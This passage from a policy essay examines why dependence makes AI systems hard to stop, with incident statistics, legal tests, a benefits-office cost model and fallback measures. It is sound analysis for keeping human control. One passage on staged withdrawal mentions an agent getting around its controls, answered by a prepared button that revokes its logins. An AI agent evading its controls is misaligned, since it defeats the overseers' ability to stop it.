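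The survey also leaves out M-25-21 and laws that regulate a particular activity, such as driving. Regulators have used older powers to stop AI systems many times. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, obtained a court order that bars the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its shops. The survey supports the claim that governments have few general rules for stopping AI better than it supports the claim that they can rarely stop it.

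### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

Perez also studied what happened after AI systems caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported incidents. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents. Where they disagreed, he judged some cases himself and applied fixed rules to the rest. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

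| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| Someone could have stopped it but didn't | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible in principle, but the technology was missing | 126 |

In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the AI system. Most stops happened because a company withdrew its product or an agency or court intervened. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system.

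Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of harmful systems stayed in use. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in California. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop because the collision was already over. The database is also a poor sample of AI failures, since people are less likely to report a fault that somebody caught in time.

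The finding that legal authority was missing in 506 of 632 cases depends heavily on how the study treats deepfakes and other AI-generated content on online platforms. Its rules automatically classified these cases as lacking legal authority, and Claude cited that rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506. Someone who thinks platforms lack reliable ways to screen such content could classify many of these cases as technical failures instead.

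The result also differs for the systems that worry people most. Technology was the missing element in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and in 30 of 35 cases involving agents, a category of autonomous systems that includes robots and self-driving cars. However, 32% of incidents involving agents ended in a stop, compared with 18% for systems without such autonomy.

Before any corrections, Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez chose 24 difficult or important cases in which they agreed, rechecked them, and changed five.

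### Was dependence the obstacle?

These results count against the broad claim that AI systems are hard to stop because people depend on them. In most of the recorded incidents, the obstacle was something other than dependence. Public services don't depend on deepfakes, for example, and a legal duty to remove them might have been enough to get them taken down.

But the study had no category for dependence, so it could not have identified dependence as the obstacle. It covered whether anyone had the authority and technical capacity to stop a system, but not whether the institution could bear the result. If a manager left a faulty model on because claims would have piled up without it, the incident would probably be among the 340 in which someone could have stopped the system but didn't.

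Dependence is unlikely to explain most of those 340 cases. A company may keep a harmful product running because it makes money, managers don't believe the complaints, or nobody has told them about the harm. A researcher could get a better answer by recording why the owner kept the product running in each case, though public reports may not contain the reason.

Dependence might also help explain why legal authority was missing in some cases. American courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after journalists reported racial bias in its scores. Perez classified this as a lack of authority to withdraw the program. Perhaps courts were reluctant to give it up because it had become part of their routine. But judges had sentenced people without such scores for centuries, so they could hardly have claimed to need it.

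The incident study therefore supports a narrower argument that dependence is one of several obstacles and matters mainly for AI that does necessary work inside an institution. Few of the recorded incidents involve such AI.

### How dependence enters the legal test

An American court deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order, normally considers whether the person seeking it is likely to win the case, whether they are likely to suffer harm that a later judgment can't repair, whose hardship is greater, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Dependence on an AI system is relevant to the last two.

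The Supreme Court set out this test in 2008 in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California because it could harm whales. The Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. It thought the public's interest in a well-trained Navy outweighed the possible harm. An agency could make a similar argument about a model its staff need for urgent work.

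A court that rules against an agency may still let it carry on for a while. American courts sometimes leave an unlawful rule in force while the agency corrects it, if cancelling it at once would be too disruptive. English courts can postpone the effect of an order cancelling an unlawful decision. They must consider the damage to good administration and the interests of people who have relied on the decision.

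Dependence can also affect whether a court upholds a regulator's order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. He also cited the effect on the local economy and the country's energy supply. The government replaced the order with a similar one, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt. An AI provider could make the same arguments against an order suspending its model for every customer, especially if the fault affects only some uses.

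In the EU, the comparable test is proportionality. Courts generally ask whether a measure suits its purpose, whether a less restrictive one would work, and whether its disadvantages are excessive. An authority that wanted to recall the benefits office's model might have to explain why having caseworkers check the rejected claims wouldn't be enough. The more the office depends on the model, the harder a complete stop is to justify.

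Some proposals explicitly recognize that shutting down an AI system could disrupt services that depend on it. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The U.S. Congress bill would require the Secretary to consider the same risk when writing rules about the shutdown capability, and it suggests moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A stop order itself, however, only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must tell the model's users how the order might affect them, but the bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh those effects before issuing it, though a company that appealed would surely raise them. Korea's law lets the recipient of a shutdown request refuse for "good cause", which might include the danger to people who rely on the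 system.

### The same fault in two offices

Suppose two benefits offices use the same AI model, and each receives 10,000 claims a day. The first sends only 1,000 to the AI and has caseworkers sort the rest. If the AI is off, the caseworkers can sort 9,900 a day by working overtime. The second is the thinly staffed office from the queue model, which sends all its claims to the AI and can sort only 4,000 a day by hand.

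Neither office tested the model as the law required, so claimants have a good case against both. They ask a court to stop the model for 30 days while experts look for a suspected fault. There is a 60% chance that the model is wrongly rejecting claims. If it is, leaving it running for those 30 days will do $5 million of harm at the first office and $50 million at the second. As before, delaying one claim by one day costs $1.

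| | Lightly used model | Heavily used model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the model sorts each day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims staff can sort by hand each day | 9,900 | 4,000 |
| Backlog after 30 days | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| Cost of the delay | $50,000 | $35.1 million |
| Expected harm from leaving the model on | $3 million | $30 million |
| Better choice | Stop | Leave it on |

The second office uses the model ten times as much, so the expected harm from the fault is ten times as large. But stopping the model there costs about 700 times as much, because its staff can't absorb the work. (The first office's overtime pay would add something to its cost, but not enough to change the answer.)

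A judge could easily reach the same result, though without putting a dollar value on each day of waiting. At both offices, the claimants are likely to win, and some could lose their homes before the trial if the model wrongly rejects them. Stopping the model at the first office would barely inconvenience anyone else. At the second, it would delay payments to many people uninvolved in the case, so the judge could reasonably refuse to order it.

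That outcome seems to reward the second office for letting its caseworkers go. American courts often give little weight to harm that a party has brought on itself, so a judge might disregard the office's own costs. But claimants didn't choose its staffing levels, and ignoring the delay would punish them for the office's decision.

The judge could order a less drastic remedy, such as having caseworkers check every rejection while the model continues to sort claims. If the model rejects 1,000 claims a day and a caseworker can review 20, this would take 50 caseworkers. The American road-safety agency took a similar approach in 2023, when it had Tesla recall about two million vehicles over its Autosteer feature. Tesla sent out a software update with extra warnings and restrictions, and owners kept driving their cars.

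A judge could also order the office to stop using the system after a delay of, say, six months, so that it has time to hire staff or connect another model. The judge would probably need to set dates for each step and ask for evidence of progress, because an office that did nothing, or let more caseworkers leave, could return after six months and argue truthfully that stopping would now be even more harmful.

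## Measures that keep withdrawal possible, and what they cost

If a court gives an office six months to stop using its AI model, the office has to spend that time rebuilding what it lost, such as staff who can do the work or software that accepts another model. Keeping these in place from the start costs less than many managers probably expect. The exception is a complete second workforce, which can cost more than the model saves.

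### Keeping staff in practice

AccComp's accountants had to relearn their skills, though *AI Debris* (2026) reports that organisations often expect human skills to return naturally once they remove an AI system. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) explains why even a careful organisation may let such skills decline. It models an organisation that decides how much manual practice and training to pay for when its staff look for errors with the help of an AI checker.

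In the simulation, an organisation using the least accurate of three checkers finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most accurate checker, it finds 99.3% of errors, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The best checker leaves people so little to add while it works that practice is no longer worthwhile. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points after ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once.

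Gan and Gan then require that staff always be able to find at least half the errors unaided. This raises costs by about 15% with the best checker, which is still by far the cheapest of the three, and does not raise them with the two weaker ones. A stricter rule would cost more, because finding 90% of errors takes about 3.4 times as much skill as finding half.

A promise to retrain people after the model fails is a poor substitute. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and training takes four months to have any effect, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then. (They could start with less if doing the work by hand kept them in practice, as it probably would in a benefits office.)

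If each of the imaginary benefits office's 200 caseworkers spends one day a month sorting claims without the AI model, the practice costs about $870,000 a year, assuming each caseworker costs $80,000 for 220 working days. In the queue model, this practice cuts the cost of a 30-day stop from $16.5 million to $4.5 million, so it pays for itself if such a stop happens at least once in 14 years. Keeping 100 extra caseworkers saves more in each stop but costs $8 million a year, so it pays for itself only if a stop happens about every four years.

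Nobody knows whether one day a month is enough. Regulators in other fields have had to set minimum practice requirements. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they return. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in 90 days. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends regular rotations for defence and aerospace in which operators work without AI and managers track how well they do.

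Someone also has to record how often staff practice working without automation. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, but a government auditor found in 2016 that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

Hospitals provide some evidence that people can go back to manual work. Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, reviewed the records of 250 inpatients after a hospital lost its electronic prescribing system in July 2025. Staff wrote prescriptions on paper over two weekends. The review found two minor copying errors, no delays and no harm to patients. But the doctors had already been choosing the drugs themselves, and the software only handled the prescriptions. Caseworkers who have relied on a model to make judgements would probably find it harder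 to go back.

### What a useful exercise measures

Shelby writes that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control", and wants firms to test theirs by using them. For the benefits office, this means switching off the model for a day and recording what happens:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time to revert | Time from the order to stop until caseworkers are sorting claims at a steady rate |
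| Claims handled | Claims sorted each hour, compared with the number in the contingency plan |
| Errors | Share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch, and of sound claims that they wrongly reject |
| Time to clear the backlog | Days from the model's return until the queue is back to its usual length |
| Missing steps | Every task that staff can't finish without the model |

A large hospital collected figures like these when it shut down its information system for about 90 minutes to upgrade it. According to *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*, it had 1,936 inpatients at the time, and staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system. Nurses took about eight minutes on average to confirm a prescription, and carrying it out took 18 minutes and 40 seconds in total. These times are a poor guide to a sudden failure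 on a busy afternoon, because the shutdown began at two in the morning and every department knew about it in advance. For that reason, an office should hold some exercises without warning.

The most valuable result of testing a fallback plan may be finding the steps it lacks. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases from several countries, describes a French hospital that had to cancel operations because it had lost the digital records showing which instruments were sterile. Elsewhere, staff lost paging and also door access, which a plan for going back to paper might easily overlook.

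Planning for one department can also leave gaps. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), describe a London intensive care unit that kept working through an eight-hour failure because it had offline charts and a plan for switching to paper. The wider hospital had no such plan, so staff took longer to find out what had failed.

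Gan and Gan suggest testing staff by planting known errors in otherwise correct cases and counting false alarms, because someone who rejected every case would catch every error. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish staff who find half the errors from staff who find 90%. It is too small to show a gradual loss of skill from one test to the next, so an office would have to pool results from many people or compare tests further apart.

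Short exercises are cheap. In the queue model, a one-day stop costs the well-staffed office 5,000 case-days of delay, or $5,000, and the thinly staffed office $39,000. A five-day exercise would cost 25 times as much in both, though it might reveal problems that take longer to appear, such as exhausted staff. The office could simulate longer stops. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* does this for hospitals by comparing how long treatment takes with and without a working system. A simulation puts no patient or claimant at risk, but it needs realistic figures for how fast people work, which come from live exercises.

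### Other models in reserve

Shelby also recommends a common interface, a layer of software between an institution's applications and its models, so that engineers can replace a model without rewriting every application. Building one takes engineering time, and the office has to give up features that only one supplier offers. The office also still has to test any new model. It can keep a second model ready by giving it a tenth of the claims every day, so that staff notice its quirks before they have to rely on it.

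After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a security executive suggested that companies mix frontier models with older and open-weight ones, according to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't retire a customer's copy. But the customer has to pay for the computers and the people who run them, and the model may be less capable than the one it replaces.

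A weaker model can still greatly reduce delays. Suppose the thinly staffed office uses an open-weight model for only the 5,000 simplest claims a day, while caseworkers sort another 4,000. A 30-day stop of its main model would then cause 1.35 million case-days of delay instead of 35.1 million.

The best choice of reserve depends on why the main model is unavailable:

| Problem | Another supplier's model | Older version from the same supplier | Open-weight model on the office's computers | Practised staff |
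|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has an outage or withdraws its service | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps | Help |
| An upgrade makes the model worse | Helps | Helps if the supplier still runs it | Helps | Help |
| Many models share the same fault | May not help | May not help | May not help | Help |
| A court or minister bans AI for this work | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Help |

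(Staff help only up to the number of claims they can handle.)

The risk that two models share a fault is substantial. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of misreading a new benefit rule. If their errors were independent, the second model would misread the rule in 10% of the cases where the first did. With a correlation of 0.78, it would do so in about 80%.

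This calculation is only an illustration, because forecasting differs from sorting claims and GPT-4o is an old model. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), the amount of excess agreement researchers find between models can also change drastically with the baseline they choose. Models may agree on wrong answers partly because some questions are hard for all of them. Whatever the reason, if an office's fallback model fails on the same difficult claims as its main model, switching won't help those claimants.

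Models can also share a fault that comes from the office using them. Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. If the benefits office has loaded an outdated rent table, every model it connects will use the wrong figures.

### Stopping in stages

An office can often reduce the danger from an AI system before it gives up the whole service. An agent that sorts claims, writes to claimants and pays them could lose its permissions in this order:

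1. A caseworker has to approve each payment and letter.
2. The agent only sorts claims, and staff do everything else.
3. The agent keeps sorting, but only so that engineers can look for the fault. Nobody acts on its results.
4. The office switches the agent off.

This makes stopping more feasible because a manager who can't do without the sorting may still be able to do without automatic payments. She also needs less evidence for the first step. However, staff have to learn each arrangement. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) expects critical infrastructure to switch between degrees of automation in a similar way, and says this needs substantial investment in simulation, exercises and operator experience.

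Withdrawing in stages suits a model that makes mistakes, but it works badly against an agent that is getting around its controls, because each stage gives the agent more time. To stop such an agent, the office needs something like the "Big Red Button" in Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, a simple action prepared in advance that reverses whatever caused the trouble. Here, it would cancel all the agent's logins at once.

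During a stop, staff can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's model, staff at the organisation with the best checker find 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails if they wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% if they wrongly flag 20%. A bank could do this for a few days by holding more payments as suspicious, but that would inconvenience many honest customers.

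### Delaying what can't be undone

Perez proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions by AI agents become final, so a person has time to intervene. A bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or an office might keep deleted files recoverable.

The benefits office's AI agent misread a new rule about rent and got 150 claims wrong in six hours. If the office had held each payment for a day, it could have corrected all 150 before any money went out. But if the agent completes 4,000 claims a day, 250 days a year, a one-day hold adds a million case-days of delay annually. At the usual price of $1 per case-day, that is $1 million a year, which is a lot to pay for protection against occasional failures like this one.

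Perez would limit such delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. If the office held only one payment in twenty, such as unusually large ones, the cost would fall to $50,000 a year. It could also approve regular payments a few days before they are due, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does, which gives staff time to intervene without making anyone wait. Emergency payments would have to go out immediately. Making deletions recoverable is cheaper, because for most files the main cost is storage.

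He also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them, and to practise restoring them. The benefits office would need those copies to correct the agent's mistakes and to carry on by hand.

### A legal duty to provide a minimum service

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum of essential services going when an AI system stops, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or maintaining the water supply. Each sector would have its own rules, and the authority that can order a stop would need a plan to keep working without the same AI systems. He finds no such duty in existing law. American rules on emergency planning for hospitals, electricity companies and banks cover recovery from failures but don't require these institutions to be able to work without AI.

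The main argument for a duty is that institutions don't bear all the harm when they fail. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with the middle checker finds 50% of errors at the start of an outage if it bears all the harm from the errors it misses, but only 23% if it bears 30% of that harm. A fixed minimum also avoids the need to estimate how often rare failures will happen, which an institution's own history seldom shows.

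Keeping enough staff to process only urgent cases by hand can cost much less than maintaining a full fallback. If 1,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 daily claims are urgent, 25 caseworkers could sort those by hand for $2 million a year, while sorting every claim would take 250 caseworkers and $20 million. The caseworkers would also need a quick way to find the urgent claims, such as a tick box on the form.

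This plan only works for a short time. With 25 caseworkers, 270,000 ordinary claims would be waiting after 30 days, and the office would need another 540 days to clear them. A rule that protected only urgent claims would allow this backlog, so the rule should also limit how long everyone else can wait.

An institution's minimum service may also depend on help from other institutions. *When all computers shut down* describes an Israeli general hospital that responded to a cyber-attack by stopping all procedures that weren't needed to save lives, postponing surgery and writing medical orders by hand. Ambulances took patients with mild and moderate injuries to other hospitals whenever possible. This worked because the other hospitals still had their computers. If all the hospitals had relied on the same AI model and lost it, the others might have been unable to take the extra patients. Regulators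 therefore need to check whether institutions' plans would work if they all had to use them at once, as well as whether each plan works separately.

### Approvals that expire

A regulator could approve an AI system for, say, a year and renew the approval only if the institution has shown in tests that it can withdraw the system. A fallback that exists only on paper would no longer be enough. The institution would pay for the tests, and the regulator would need people who can judge the results. The American rules for reactor operators make permission to work depend on recent practice, but they are only indirect evidence that the same approach would work for whole institutions.

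*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a strict rule that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. Under this rule, if a deployment does create them, the institution must restore its ability to stop the AI system before the system may carry out any more actions that affect safety.

Under the strict rule, a benefits office that fails the test might have to stop using its model precisely because it can't manage without it. The regulator would probably grant an extension instead, and the office could reasonably expect another the next year.

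Smaller penalties would be easier to enforce. An office that failed the test could be barred from dismissing more caseworkers or giving the model new tasks until it passed. If it failed again, it might have to return some claims to caseworkers each month. The rule would work best if it started before the office depended on the model, when a failed test would delay an expansion rather than interrupt payments.

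### Does the spare capacity use up the savings?

If the benefits office saves $6 million a year by replacing 100 caseworkers with a model, spending $8 million to keep them in reserve would make the project pointless. The objection that a fallback cancels out the savings is right when the fallback means keeping all the replaced staff.

Cheaper measures would preserve most of the savings. One practice day a month for the 100 remaining caseworkers costs about $440,000 a year. If a second model costs another $500,000 to test and keep ready, the office would still save about $5 million of the original $6 million. It would then be well protected against losing its supplier, but a month without any AI would still cause serious delays. The office would need more caseworkers to prevent that, and whether they are worth paying for depends on how much harm the delays would do. Extra caseworkers could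 also do other useful work in normal times, such as reviewing rejections, so only part of their cost is for insurance.

Another objection is that people forget how to use a fallback they rarely need. This is true, and the best remedy is to use it more often. Google found that its teams were relying too heavily on Chubby, an internal service, because it almost never failed. Its engineers began to take Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when real failures hadn't already pushed its availability below the target. These outages exposed unreasonable dependencies on Chubby soon after teams created them. A benefits office couldn't interrupt payments so casually, but it could have staff process a random tenth of its claims without the model for a day. That would test their skills and reveal missing steps, though it wouldn't show whether they could handle all the claims.

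### Political pressure and foreign cut-offs

Measures that make it easier to withdraw a dangerous model also make it easier to withdraw a good one for bad reasons. Some agencies dropped Claude within days of an order that a judge later blocked, while the military, which depended on it, took months. Dependence can therefore give a company some protection against an unlawful order.

But it protects any company whose product is hard to replace, including one whose model is dangerous. Limits on the orders themselves are a better safeguard. Perez proposes that emergency stop orders should state their reasons, expire soon unless officials show again that they are necessary, and say what has to happen before the system can restart. Anyone affected should be able to get a prompt review. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not meet this standard, since the government never published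 it and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Perez also wants systems to verify who has sent a stop command, so that an impostor can't shut down a service.

Being able to cut others off from a model is different from being able to do without it yourself. The Commerce Department could bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models without preparing any fallback. A benefits office whose caseworkers are practised at working without a model gains no power over anyone else, but it loses less if a supplier or foreign government cuts it off. This fallback makes threats to cut off the office less effective, though it could also make an unjustified order easier to obey and so might weaken opposition to it.

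An office outside the United States may need a fallback because its AI model has a dangerous fault or because the US government has blocked access to it. Caseworkers who have stayed in practice can take over in either case. An open-weight model on the office's own computers also helps in both, unless it has the same fault. A second American supplier is less useful against a block, because one export order could cover both companies.

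A government that wants independence might instead build a national model and dismiss the caseworkers. It would no longer risk losing access to a foreign model, but if its own model turned out to be faulty, the government could be just as unable to stop using it.
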